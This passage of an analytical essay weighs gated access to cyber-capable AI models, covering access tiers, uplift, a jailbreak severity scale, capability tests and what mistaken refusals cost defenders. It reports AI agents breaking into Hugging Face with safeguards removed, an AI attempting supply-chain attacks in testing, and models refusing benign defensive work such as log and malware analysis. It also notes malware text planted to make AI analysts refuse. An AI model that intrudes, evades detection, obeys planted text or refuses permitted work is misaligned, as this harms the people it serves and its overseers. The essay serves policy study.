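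She can't apply for the next tier as an individual, however good her record is. She could form a company and report the next flaw she finds under the company's name, since a recent CVE credit is one of the proofs Anthropic accepts from testing firms. She would also need a business account and would have to meet the tier's security requirements, which is a lot of paperwork for one person. If the hospital hired her to test its systems, her individual approval would not cover the work, because it would be for a client.

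The four-person firm, which tests the security of hospitals and other small organizations, needs Red Team Access because its testers write exploits. It has to apply from a business account on Anthropic's developer platform or Enterprise plan, since the cheaper Team plan allows only Defense Access. The firm must show evidence of its work and attest that it has phishing-resistant logins, company-controlled devices, outbound network controls and background checks. Its testers have used their own laptops for years, so buying and managing company devices may be harder for them than proving their hacking skills.

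Anthropic aims to review these applications in two weeks, but it says reviews are taking longer because of high demand. If the firm meets the requirements for Defense Access, it receives that tier while it waits. Full Red Team approval covers only the firm's own systems, so the firm must also apply to offer a managed service, and the target for that review is about one week. If it submits the second application only after Anthropic approves the first, it will wait at least three weeks before it can use the model on a hospital's login page.

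The firm can then use the model to attack the hospital's page, as long as the firm's own staff operate the model. The hospital may receive the finished report but may not prompt the model or see its raw output. If the hospital asks the firm to test something more dangerous, such as the system that controls the drug pumps, the firm may need Specialized Access, which Anthropic requires for attack tests on critical infrastructure. Anthropic's examples are flight systems, power grids and transfers between banks, so the firm would have to ask whether drug pumps count.

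The power company's red team can get started more easily because it belongs to an established organization and tests that organization's own systems. It can get Red Team Access by documenting the company's security program, the team's work, and the company's listing in its sector's registry. The target turnaround is also two weeks. This tier lets the team attack the company's office network and customer website, and the team doesn't need approval for client work.

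Attacking the systems that control the grid requires Specialized Access. A company has to show that it is authorized to test them and explain what it can't do with Red Team Access. Anthropic reviews each application in depth with the US government and sets no target for how long the review takes. During the review, the company keeps any lower tier it qualifies for.

If Anthropic approves the application, at most 25 people can use the new tier, and they need single sign-on and managed devices with malware protection. They still can't use the model to cause physical damage or a denial of service. A replica of the control system would be the sensible place to test attacks that might trip a breaker, and most power companies would insist on one anyway. The approval doesn't cover outside testers, so any firm the company hires for this work must submit its own application to the program.

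## Uplift to attackers

Every access tier withholds some AI help from people outside it. The protection this gives a potential target, such as a hospital, depends on what those people could do without that help. An attacker who can already get past the hospital's login page with a free tool loses very little by being denied AI help.

### Capability, uplift and harm

A model's capability is what it can do when asked, such as breaking into a badly written login page. Uplift is what an attacker can do with the model beyond what other available tools already allow. Harm is the damage that results, for instance if the attacker copies patient records and sells them.

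Suppose a model can break into 65 of 100 flawed login pages, and a criminal with a free scanner can already break into 60. With both tools, he can break into 66, so the model's capability is 65 pages but its uplift is only six. A second model that can break into just 20 pages, all of which the scanner fails on, is less capable but gives him an uplift of 20. Neither model leads to harm if he never attacks anyone, or if his target's staff stop him in time.

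AI assistance can also save attackers time or money without giving them new abilities. A criminal who could already break into a hospital's website in a week may now do it in an hour, which lets him target many more hospitals.

The size of the uplift depends heavily on which other tools attackers are assumed to have. For the developer of a gated model, the right comparison is with an attacker using the best AI available elsewhere, which might be an open-weight model or a stolen account. A comparison with an attacker who has no AI would overstate how much uplift the gate prevents.

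### Anthropic's severity scale

Anthropic's draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale is an attempt to put a number on this. It rates jailbreaks on four axes:

- Capability gain, which Anthropic also calls uplift, is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond his existing tools. The top score of 4 is for output at the level of an expert, or output that greatly speeds up experts. The score is lower if much of the output is wrong and an expert has to sort through it.
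- Breadth is how many different targets and tasks the same technique works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill with AI models an attacker needs to turn a known technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can learn the technique. A public jailbreak gets full marks. One that took specialists months to find, and that a trusted reporter has kept confidential, scores zero.

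Anthropic adds up the scores to get a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the last. Reviewers can raise the result but not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, even if it is public and works on everything.

The rule about zero makes sense. Each step on the scale multiplies the seriousness, so adding scores amounts to multiplying the factors behind them, and a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new is harmless however many people know about it.

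In Anthropic's example, someone jailbreaks a model and gets it to find Log4Shell, the Log4j flaw that an Alibaba Cloud engineer reported in 2021. The jailbreak would have been serious in December 2021, when Anthropic assumes no other tool could have found the flaw. Today every scanner detects it, so the same jailbreak with the same output rates CJS-0.

When several developers use a moving baseline, each can give the others reason to loosen their safeguards. If one company releases a model that finds a certain kind of flaw for anyone who asks, the measured uplift of its competitors' models falls. Each decision would be correct on its own, yet attackers could end up with more help than any of the companies wanted to give. The scale can't account for this because it rates one jailbreak at a time.

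### What the strongest models can do

OpenAI said in November 2026 that researchers using GPT-6 Cyber had found 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser. According to Shao, they also developed working exploits for 948 flaws, 588 of them previously unknown, in the Linux kernel, the core software of many servers. A July study with GPT-5.6 Sol had produced less than a fifth as many Linux exploits.

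These numbers are very large for software that experts have inspected for years. But the Linux exploits help only someone who already has an ordinary account on the machine, so an outside attacker would first need another way in. Researchers worked with the model to produce these results, which don't separate the model's contribution from their own. Some of the increase since July could reflect more effort rather than a better model.

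The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether models could break into a network without human help. Its hardest simulated company network, Zero Energy, has strong security controls and no planted way in, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Each model started on a separate machine with no passwords for the company's systems. Without hints, it had to obtain the scrambled form of an administrator's password in the research department.

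GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs on AISI's hardened cyber range. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth (EconoTimes, *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests*, 2026). GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 (Zorz, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026), far less than a penetration tester charges for a day. As recently as April, AISI was reporting that Claude Mythos Preview could get through a small, weakly defended network.

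AISI turned off the models' safeguards, so the result doesn't show what a member of the public could get from them. Zorz lists other limits. The network had automatic protection on its machines, but no person or AI system responded to alarms, even though the runs lasted many hours. AISI had switched off one set of Windows protections because it didn't work well in the simulation. A mistake in the router's settings let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the outer machines.

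A hospital's network might be harder to attack than Zero Energy because someone may notice the intruder, or easier because real organizations accumulate old, neglected systems that Zero Energy lacks. AISI tested the models' capabilities but did not measure how much they would help a human attacker.

OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cyber ability on September 1. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that a model can reach this threshold in either of two ways. It can develop working exploits for unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, without human intervention. Or it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

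Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better than Sol on this test, and found and exploited two previously unknown flaws while taking it. In a separate expert-led assessment, Astra took over a computer by having a well-protected browser open a file. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that this took 29 hours on a version without some of the browser's usual protections, and another 12 hours on the official release.

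OpenAI notes that its published benchmark results reflect Daybreak Blue access, so an ordinary customer would get less help. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests, Astra itself refused 91.5% of requests, a big improvement on Sol's 59%, but it still failed to refuse about one in 12.

Outside testing produced slightly less dramatic results. Irregular, the security company where most of the Linder et al. team worked, evaluated Astra in cooperation with OpenAI. The table gives the success rates from Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

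| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on real software and devices: easy | 14% | 63% |
| The same: medium | 15% | 30% |
| The same: hard | 17% | 39% |
| The same: elite | 0% | 0% |
| Long attacks with many stages | 27% | 59% |
| Short network attack tasks | 94% | 100% |
| Short tasks in finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Evading detection | 51% | 52% |

The difficulty labels are poor predictions, since both models did better on "hard" challenges than on "medium" ones. The rating is defined by hardened targets, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened one, so in September the rating was based mainly on OpenAI's own tests. AISI's result in December supports the rating, because Astra got into a well-protected network when given only a goal.

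The last row may matter most to a hospital. Astra was much better than Sol at breaking in but no better at avoiding detection, and Zero Energy had no live defenders. Tests with live defenders might therefore show a smaller advance over Sol.

### People attacking with and without a model

To measure uplift, researchers need to compare people who have a model with similar people who don't. RAND, a US research organization, ran a randomized trial of this kind for AISI between September 2025 and January 2026, described in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). In the trial, 157 people attempted three complete attacks on practice systems, and half of them could use leading AI models of 2025, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

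The models made little difference. On the easiest attack, access to AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with technical backgrounds. Hardly anyone finished the harder attacks, with or without AI. Most of the effects were not statistically significant, but this is weak evidence against uplift because a trial of this size could easily miss a moderate effect. Refusals also hindered participants. Half of the people with AI received at least one refusal, and 40% of those people had to follow up three or more times.

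Newer models soon surpassed these results. For *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), some of the same researchers gave the challenges to Claude Code running Sonnet and Opus 4.6, which were publicly available in April 2026. The models solved every challenge, each in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and the operator did little except deal with frozen processes.

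The retest had no human participants, so it doesn't show how many novices would succeed. In the trial, people had to understand a chatbot's advice and carry it out, and most couldn't. But an agent carries out the attack itself, so a novice no longer needs to understand much of it.

People with some experience also gain a great deal. In *Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 40 participants each spent eight hours attacking identical copies of a test network. The researchers matched them in pairs, mainly by penetration testing experience, and let one randomly chosen member of each pair use Claude Code with a DeepSeek model.

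| | With the model | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Average score for flaws found | 65.95 | 26.75 |
| Average number of findings | 15.3 | 5.6 |
| Got a result on an internal machine | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Strayed outside the permitted targets | 15 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

The person with the model scored higher in 18 of the 20 pairs, but the highest score, 158, went to someone working without it. The model working alone scored 76 and never reached the internal network, so human direction still mattered a lot, at least with this model. A criminal loses nothing by straying outside the permitted targets, which is a serious fault in a hired tester.

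Both controlled studies compared working with AI to working without it, so neither measured how much help a gate withholds. Yu and colleagues chose the DeepSeek model partly because it seldom refused requests during authorized testing. Criminals could use the same model, so a gate at OpenAI or Anthropic would not deny them the advantage that Yu and colleagues found. A more useful experiment would give one group a gated model and the other the best open-weight model. Until someone runs it, estimates have to come from comparing the models directly.

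### Novices and experts

It is still unclear who gains most from AI. The RAND trial hints that novices do, as does EURECOM's *Decompiling the Synergy* (2025), a study of reverse engineering, which means working out what a compiled program does. The study found that AI brought novices up to an expert's level of understanding. It also rated finding vulnerabilities as the worst use of AI, but that is no longer true of the leading models.

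Two articles about NeuroGrid, a hacking contest that compared 120 teams using AI agents with 958 human-only teams, differ on whether AI helps weaker or stronger teams more. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that the AI teams' advantage in solving challenges was largest among lower-ranked teams. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports big productivity gains for experienced teams and weaker results for less skilled ones. The articles may be using different measures. The teams also chose whether to use AI, so the contest can't establish which skill level benefits more from it.

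Whether AI helps novices or experts more probably depends on the task. Novices gain most on work that experts can already do, because an agent can now do it for the novice. Experts gain most on work at the limit of what anyone can do, such as GPT-6 Cyber's Linux exploits, where someone has to choose the targets and recognize a promising lead.

Uplift to novices and uplift to skilled groups call for different responses. Restricting the newest model does little about novices, who by April 2026 could already get a large uplift from models on general sale. A skilled group's uplift comes more from the latest abilities, which gated access can withhold for a time, but such a group is also better at getting past the restrictions.

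### Attacks in the autumn of 2026

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said on November 24, 2026 that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were using "agentic offensive frameworks", programs originally built for red teams that let an AI agent run an attack. The most prominent was Artex, which was reportedly used in an attack on the European Commission in October.

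The NCSC blamed the rise largely on these frameworks being widely available and easy to combine with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The spies who posed as security testers in 2025 had to deceive a model that its developer could monitor, but an attacker with his own copy of an open-weight model does not have to.

According to the NCSC, the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses with tools that a typical attacker could already get. They had gained speed, persistence and low cost. The agency still called this an uplift, rightly, because a hospital that a human attacker might have overlooked is much less safe from an agent that tries every target. But this uplift differs from the kind in the capability tests, since nothing the NCSC described required a model that could break into Zero Energy.

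The attacks were also noisy and therefore easy to detect, which fits Irregular's finding about evasion. The NCSC warned that future frameworks might be stealthier. It added that ordinary good practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen.

Three weeks earlier, British officials had sounded less sure that attacks were increasing. They pointed to a surge in newly discovered flaws but said experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Both statements can be true if attackers were mostly using older flaws. The evidence may also have changed quickly. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a wave of critical disclosures in late October that people began calling "Black October" and that strained emergency responders.

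This is fairly good evidence that attackers get much of their AI help from models and accounts that no verification program covers. It doesn't show how large the uplift is, because nobody knows how many of the attacks would have happened without AI.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Researchers estimate how long gated access can keep a cyber capability from attackers by finding which older closed model the best open-weight model now matches on cyber tasks.

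AISI published its first estimate in July 2026, based on GLM-5.2. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry made a similar comparison for the research group Epoch AI, using the later GLM-5.3. The most recent measurement is in AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 2026).

| Measurement | Open-weight model | Closed model or level it matches | Lag |
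|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) on short tasks; Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) on simulated networks | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | The best closed models of 6 to 7 months earlier | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro (October 2026, weights published in November) | Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) on three simulated networks | About 4 months to release, 5 to published weights |

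The lag was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 and has since narrowed, although AISI thought in December that it had "broadly held" since July. Opus 4.6 was one of the models that solved the challenges in the RAND retest, so the July result suggests that by June an attacker could probably have solved them with GLM-5.2 and no account. Open models are also much cheaper to run, as The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* points out, so an attacker can afford more attempts.

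A lead of a few months can mean a large gap in ability. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports a February 2026 estimate that the length of cyber tasks models can complete had been doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a model four to seven months ahead can handle tasks about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long. Later models beat the trend, so the real difference may be bigger. This is why a joint British and American test in July could find an earlier model, Kimi K3, performing "significantly below" the newest closed models even though open models were only months behind (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

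If the lag stays between four and seven months, an open-weight model will match GPT-6 Astra's September abilities sometime between January and April 2027. This is a rough projection. Neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 completed AISI's hardest network, and the lag could be longer for a model specially trained for attacks, such as GPT-6 Cyber. It could be shorter in practice, since an attacker with a stolen account doesn't have to wait for an open model.

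The delay applies to each new ability separately. When an open model catches up with Mythos 5, a gate on Mythos 5 loses most of its value, but by then there is usually a stronger closed model to restrict. As long as closed models keep improving, gates can keep most attackers several months behind the best tools, although the tools those attackers have will also improve.

### Patching within the lag

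Project Zero's figures suggest that software makers can usually write a patch in four months. But volunteer projects struggle to keep up, and the number of flaws to fix is still growing. The NCSC's chief executive said in November that the Linux kernel project alone had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month.

A patch protects a hospital only after someone installs it, and installation is probably the harder part. Hospital staff have to check that an update won't break the systems doctors rely on, and some of those systems can't go offline during the day. The attacks the NCSC described in November succeeded by exploiting weaknesses that good practice would have removed, which means many organizations were already behind when the new flaws appeared. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that, after the Zero Energy result, the agency advised organizations to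 expose less to the internet and to patch within hours. Few hospitals can do that for every system they run.

AI can help defenders, but they can't yet use it as freely as attackers can. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that David Chismon, a senior NCSC official, made this argument in September. An attacker's agent can fail at nine hospitals and still succeed at the tenth, but a defender's agent that installs a bad update on a hospital's servers may do as much damage as an intruder.

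The lag is therefore long enough for most vendors to write patches, but not for every hospital to install them. Some old equipment will never get a patch, but a hospital can use the time to disconnect it from the internet or put it behind a firewall. For flaws that only the newest models can find, the lag helps only if defenders get to use those models first and report what they find.

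## What refusals and gates cost defenders

Defenders benefit from the months before open-weight models catch up only if they can get help from the better models during that time. Safeguards meant to stop attackers hinder defenders in three ways. A model or classifier may block a defender's work, a developer may keep her waiting while it reviews her application, or she may not try at all because she expects a refusal or fears trouble for asking.

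The chilling effect is lawful, useful work that people give up or avoid because of a rule aimed at others. Suppose a student suspects a flaw in a hospital's login software, hears that security questions can get an account suspended, and picks another project. An AI developer can count the requests it blocks and the days an application takes, but it has no record of a question she never typed. A survey of security researchers would probably miss her too, because she never became one. Even people who do answer surveys drop projects for several reasons at once, so it is hard to know how much the rule contributed.

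### The Hugging Face investigation

The best-documented case of blocked defensive work came after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on July 16, before the company knew who had attacked it.

The agents got in through a malicious dataset. It exploited two weaknesses in how Hugging Face processes datasets, which let the agents run their own code on one of the company's servers. They then took control of the underlying machine, collected credentials for the company's cloud systems and spread to several internal clusters over a weekend. They reached some internal datasets, but Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered the public models and datasets it hosts.

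Hugging Face's monitoring, which uses language models to sort alerts, detected the intrusion. Its staff wanted AI agents to analyze a log of more than 17,000 actions to rebuild the timeline, list the credentials the attacker had touched and separate real damage from decoys. When they sent the material to leading commercial models, the developers' safeguards blocked the requests, which were full of real attack commands and exploit code. The team then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines. Hugging Face says AI analysis let the team finish in hours what would usually take days.

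In a fuller account on July 27, Hugging Face named the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which had "refused a large part of that work", according to Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. So some of the work did get through. The popular story that OpenAI's models attacked the company and then refused to help it seems to be wrong. It began as a reasonable guess, and the software developer Simon Willison was among those who assumed that OpenAI's models had refused (Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*).

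Anthropic lists analyzing logs and reverse-engineering malware as benign, so these blocks were mistakes by its own categories. But this kind of mistake was predictable, because Anthropic had widened Fable 5's safety margin about two weeks earlier.

The disruption to Hugging Face itself was probably modest. It did not say how much time it lost, but it could switch quickly because hosting open-weight models is its business. A hospital would have found switching much harder. *The safety penalty*, from Cisco's threat research group Talos, points out that buying the necessary processors can take months and that few security teams have people who can run a large model. Teams can rent capacity from a company that runs the model they choose, but Talos warns that dedicated capacity is often scarce.

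Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advised defenders to test a model they can run themselves before they need it. Apart from avoiding refusals, using such a model meant that neither the attacker's data nor the stolen credentials had to leave Hugging Face's systems. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, went further and told Fortune that closed models were dangerous to rely on during an attack. He may be right, but his company depends on open models.

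The case is weaker evidence about how criminals benefit from the imbalance, because OpenAI had removed the attacker's safeguards for a test. OpenAI (2026) explained on July 21 that it had reduced the models' refusals and left out the classifiers it uses on its public products. The British reports of attackers using open models and resold accounts are better evidence on that point.

### Whether responders had a verified route

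OpenAI opened Trusted Access for Cyber in February, and Anthropic opened its verification program in April. SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* (2026) reports that Diana Kelley, the security chief of Noma Security, later argued that no leading AI developer offered incident responders a verified way past its safeguards. Others repeated the claim, which was false if taken literally. *Stop Defending at the Refusal Boundary*, by the technology company WWT, recommends that security teams apply to both programs and says they ease restrictions on work such as reverse engineering malware. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its program after the attack and urged other defenders to apply.

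Kelley had a better point about emergencies. An application form is little use to a company that discovers an intruder on a Saturday night. The attack on Hugging Face lasted about four days, and even a two-day wait for basic access, Anthropic's current target, would have used up half of that. Rob Lee, who co-wrote a post-mortem of the incident for security chiefs, argued in a piece for SANS, a security training organization, that the fallback should be "a tested model" rather than an exception process.

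A company could avoid the wait by getting approved in advance, which makes sense for any organization with a security team. Approval still wouldn't guarantee access, because classifiers sometimes block approved users too.

A developer could also create a faster route for emergencies, for instance by accepting confirmation from a national response team. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) sensibly says that this kind of proof should come from an independent issuer, expire, be revocable, and leave a record when used. Stolen proof would still work until it expired or was revoked, which is a problem here because an intruder already inside the hospital's network is well placed to steal it.

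Attackers can also benefit from refusals more directly. According to WWT, some now put text in their malware to make an AI model refuse to analyze it. A few such sentences are easy to add, and they could stop a hospital from analyzing the malware if its automated analysis depends on one hosted model.

### Refusals in a student competition

In March 2026, Campbell and colleagues published for the company Scale AI a study of a student defense competition. It reports how often models refused defenders, which a single bad week at one company doesn't show, and every refusal in the study was a mistake.

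| Requests | Refused |
|---|---|
| All | 12.2% |
| To Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.5% |
| To GPT-4o | 10.2% |
| To Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model | 6.6% |
| System hardening (making settings safer) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |
| With attack vocabulary, such as "exploit" or "payload" | 30.5% |
| Without attack vocabulary | 11.2% |
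| With stated authorization | 21.8% |
| Without stated authorization | 11.6% |

The combination was worst of all. When a request contained both attack vocabulary and a claim of authorization, the models refused half the time.

The gap between the 30.5% and 11.2% refusal rates doesn't prove that the vocabulary caused the refusals, because students wrote the two groups of requests for different jobs. A student who types "payload" is probably asking for something more dangerous than one who doesn't, although Campbell and colleagues describe the two groups as equivalent in meaning. The evidence that claiming authorization increases refusals is stronger, because the researchers reworded the same requests without that claim and saw fewer refusals.

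The rates are also approximate, because a program identified refusals by looking for stock phrases. When the researchers compared it with human judgment on 200 answers, the program flagged 100 as refusals and the human judges flagged 70, and the two agreed 80% of the time. That works out to about 35 false alarms and five missed refusals. The program also sorted the tasks by keyword, which may help explain the strange result that models refused most often when asked to make systems safer.

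The study measured refused requests, not points lost because of them. Students could rephrase and try again, so some refusals may have delayed them by only a minute. Campbell and colleagues rightly expect refusals to cause more trouble for an automated agent, which may not retry and could leave a server unprotected without anyone noticing.

### Newer measurements

All three of those models date from 2024. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) tested ten much newer models on 430 pieces of vulnerable software. For each piece, it asked every model to find and explain a flaw, write a proof of concept that demonstrates a flaw, and write a working exploit.

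Security experts rated each proof of concept by how much work an attacker would still have to do after getting it. The researchers counted all the explanations as safe, along with 157 lower-risk proofs of concept, such as one that only crashes a program. They counted everything else as risky. Tests with two open-weight models supported this division, because a proof of concept clearly helped the models build an exploit only when it came from the risky group.

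Five of the seven closed models refused every proof of concept and every exploit, so they treated a harmless crash the same as most of an attack. The table shows results for three of these five and one open-weight model. For GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5.5, the values in the right-hand column follow from other figures in the study.

| Model | Safe requests refused | Explanations of flaws refused |
|---|---|---|
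| GPT-6 Astra | 28% | 1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 62% | 49% |
| GLM 5.3 (open-weight) | 0% | 0% |

The number for Opus 5.5 is surprising because Anthropic's policy lets all its users search source code for flaws. The temporarily wide safety margin on that model probably explains most of it. Nearly all of these cases were handovers to an older Claude model, and the study counted them as refusals without following them further. A maintainer might still have gotten a usable answer from the older model, though not the best one available.

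Pairs of experts agree on whether a proof of concept is safe or risky only 82% of the time. But even if every proof of concept were dangerous, the refused explanations would still be a substantial loss to defenders.

Developers' filters and handovers, rather than the models' own training, produced 99.5% of the closed models' refusals. This helps verified users, because an access tier can switch filters off. Switching them off may not help as much with the most attack-like work, where OpenAI's completion-rate test found that trained refusals were the main obstacle.

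Saebo and colleagues also added explanations to the requests, such as that the user worked on a security team or was testing a client's systems. On a sample of 50 tasks, the explanations lowered the share of safe requests that Opus 5.5 answered from 53.4% to between 37.0% and 50.7%. Three other models barely changed, and GPT-5.6 Terra became more willing to do risky work. The pattern in the Scale AI study therefore holds for at least one recent model, but not for all of them.

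Models usually answer ordinary security questions. *Same Request, Different Boundary* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including three GPT-5.6 models, on real questions from a security forum. The models gave full answers 199 times out of 200 on one set of clearly legitimate questions, and about three times in four on ambiguous ones. Older models rarely refused even to write or revise exploits; *PentestEval* (2025) recorded six refusals in 648 attempts.

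These results vary too much for a single refusal rate to show how much refusals hinder defenders. They barely hinder an administrator asking how to configure a firewall, but a researcher who needs to show a skeptical vendor that a crash is real may find that every leading closed model refuses to help until she gets approved.

False alarms also affect people who would not think of applying for gated access. The Batch's *Opus Outshines Even Fable, Inside the Hugging Face Hack* reports that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both refused when Andrew Ng's team asked for a security review of its own open-source project. When Willison asked Fable 5 to proofread his article about the Hugging Face attack, it switched him to a weaker model.

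### The price of waiting

Approval removes many of these blocks, but it takes time. A small testing firm needs at least three weeks to get Anthropic's permission to write exploits for clients if it applies for the two approvals one after the other. If open-weight models are four or five months behind, three weeks is about a sixth of the lead that the gate is supposed to give defenders. The firm waits only once, however, so the delay matters much less for the next model.

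Staged releases can cause much longer waits. Most defenders had to wait six months longer than Project Glasswing's first members for a chance to use a Mythos model. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, estimated the value of early access by comparing 13 large American members with Chinese technology firms, which Anthropic doesn't serve. Relative to the Chinese firms, the members more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed and took no longer to fix them.

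If other companies would have benefited to the same degree, a great many flaws stayed in their products longer than necessary. This is an upper estimate at best, because Anthropic picked members that already had strong security teams and Chinese firms disclose flaws under different rules. But the difference is too large to dismiss, and the flaws affect more than the companies themselves. Hospitals in many countries use equipment from Huawei and Lenovo, which were both excluded from Glasswing.

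### Fear of the law and fear of a flag

Most of what researchers know about chilling effects in this field concerns the law. In 2016 a working group convened by the NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, published *Vulnerability Disclosure Attitudes and Actions*, based partly on a survey of 414 security researchers. Sixty percent cited the threat of legal action as a reason they might not work with a vendor to disclose a flaw, but 92% said they generally used some form of coordinated disclosure. Fear was common, but it usually didn't stop people who had already found a flaw. The survey relied on volunteers and couldn't reach people whom the same fear had kept from looking for flaws.

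In *Quantifying the Pressure of Legal Risks on Third-party Vulnerability Research*, Gamero-Garrido, Savage and colleagues (2017) asked companies for permission to test their products and surveyed researchers about legal threats. The survey distinguished between worrying about a threat and having received one, and asked whether either had affected the researchers' choices. A survey about AI refusals would need the same distinction, because a few widely shared stories can worry thousands of people who have never had a request blocked.

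Legal threats and refusals probably deter people differently. A lawsuit is unlikely but could ruin a researcher, and it may come months after the work, whichever tools the researcher used. A refusal is immediate but does little harm, and it closes off one tool rather than the whole subject, so people can often go elsewhere, as Hugging Face did. The export controls worked more like legal threats, since HP and the student Grant Willcox each gave something up without any official telling them to.

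A researcher who uses one account for all her work could lose much more than one answer if the developer flags it, and she may not know what will trigger a flag. Delangue told Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, that "getting your account flagged" was one of the reasons to avoid closed models during an attack. Applicants also give up some privacy in the identity checks. If gates do have a chilling effect, suspensions and records are more likely to cause it than refusals are.

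The best evidence on actual behavior, from Mosk, suggests that independent bug hunters, who had no access to Mythos Preview, switched targets rather than quitting. After the launch, those who had previously worked only on member companies' code reported 57% fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many in other companies' code. They were as likely as before to be active in a given month.

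That is reassuring, and it may have helped the companies outside the program. But it isn't a clean test of gates, because the members' own teams were now finding the flaws first, which would have driven bug hunters elsewhere even without gates. It also leaves out students who never reported a first flaw.

### Who bears the cost

Large companies lose the least because they can assign someone to the application, spread the effort across dozens of users and run a second model if the first one refuses. The stronger tiers exclude independent researchers and are hard for small firms to qualify for. Students have the fewest options and are less likely to recognize a mistaken refusal or know how to work around it.

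Defenders outside rich countries have more reasons to worry. *Artificial Intelligence as Game Changer in Cybersecurity* (2026) argued in June that no African organization had access to Mythos and that no African government could change this. It predicted that attackers would benefit first when equivalent models spread. Outsiders can't fully check the claim about access, because Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries that month without naming them. Since October, organizations have been able to apply by form without an invitation. But the higher tiers still require a business account and security controls that a public hospital in a poor country may not be able to afford.

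Users can also lose access for reasons unrelated to them. When the American export controls of June 2026 led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone, SANS noted that defenders bore the burden. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) concludes that other countries should negotiate guaranteed access and keep open-weight models in reserve, since very few could build a leading model themselves. This is sensible, but it means gates and export controls give defenders abroad a reason to depend on Chinese models.

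### The developers' replies

Developers don't dispute that their safeguards block honest work. They answer that false alarms are becoming rarer and that basic approval is quick.

Some newer models refuse fewer safe requests than older ones, but not all do. In results from Saebo and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra refused far fewer requests to explain flaws than GPT-5.6 Sol, a model only about two months older. If those results are representative, OpenAI has improved a great deal on this kind of request. Anthropic also reported progress with Opus 5 and Fable 5.1, but Opus 5.5 answered a smaller share of safe requests than the older Opus 4.8 did.

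Some newer safeguards at least waste less of the user's time. Opus 4.8 processed an average of about 247,000 tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write, before a filter stopped it. Almost all of Astra's refusals came immediately. A defender who is refused immediately can look for another model before losing time, and probably money, on the first one.

There is less evidence on approval times. Anthropic's two-day figure for basic access is a target, not a measured average. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published how many applicants it approves, how long they typically wait, or how results differ by country. Both companies have these figures, and publishing them would reveal little that an attacker could use. Talos advises security teams to track their own refusal rates, which outsiders could compare with the developers' tests.

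## The argument for gated access, premise by premise

The argument for gated access depends on five premises:

1. The model gives attackers real uplift.
2. A gate withholds that uplift for long enough to matter.
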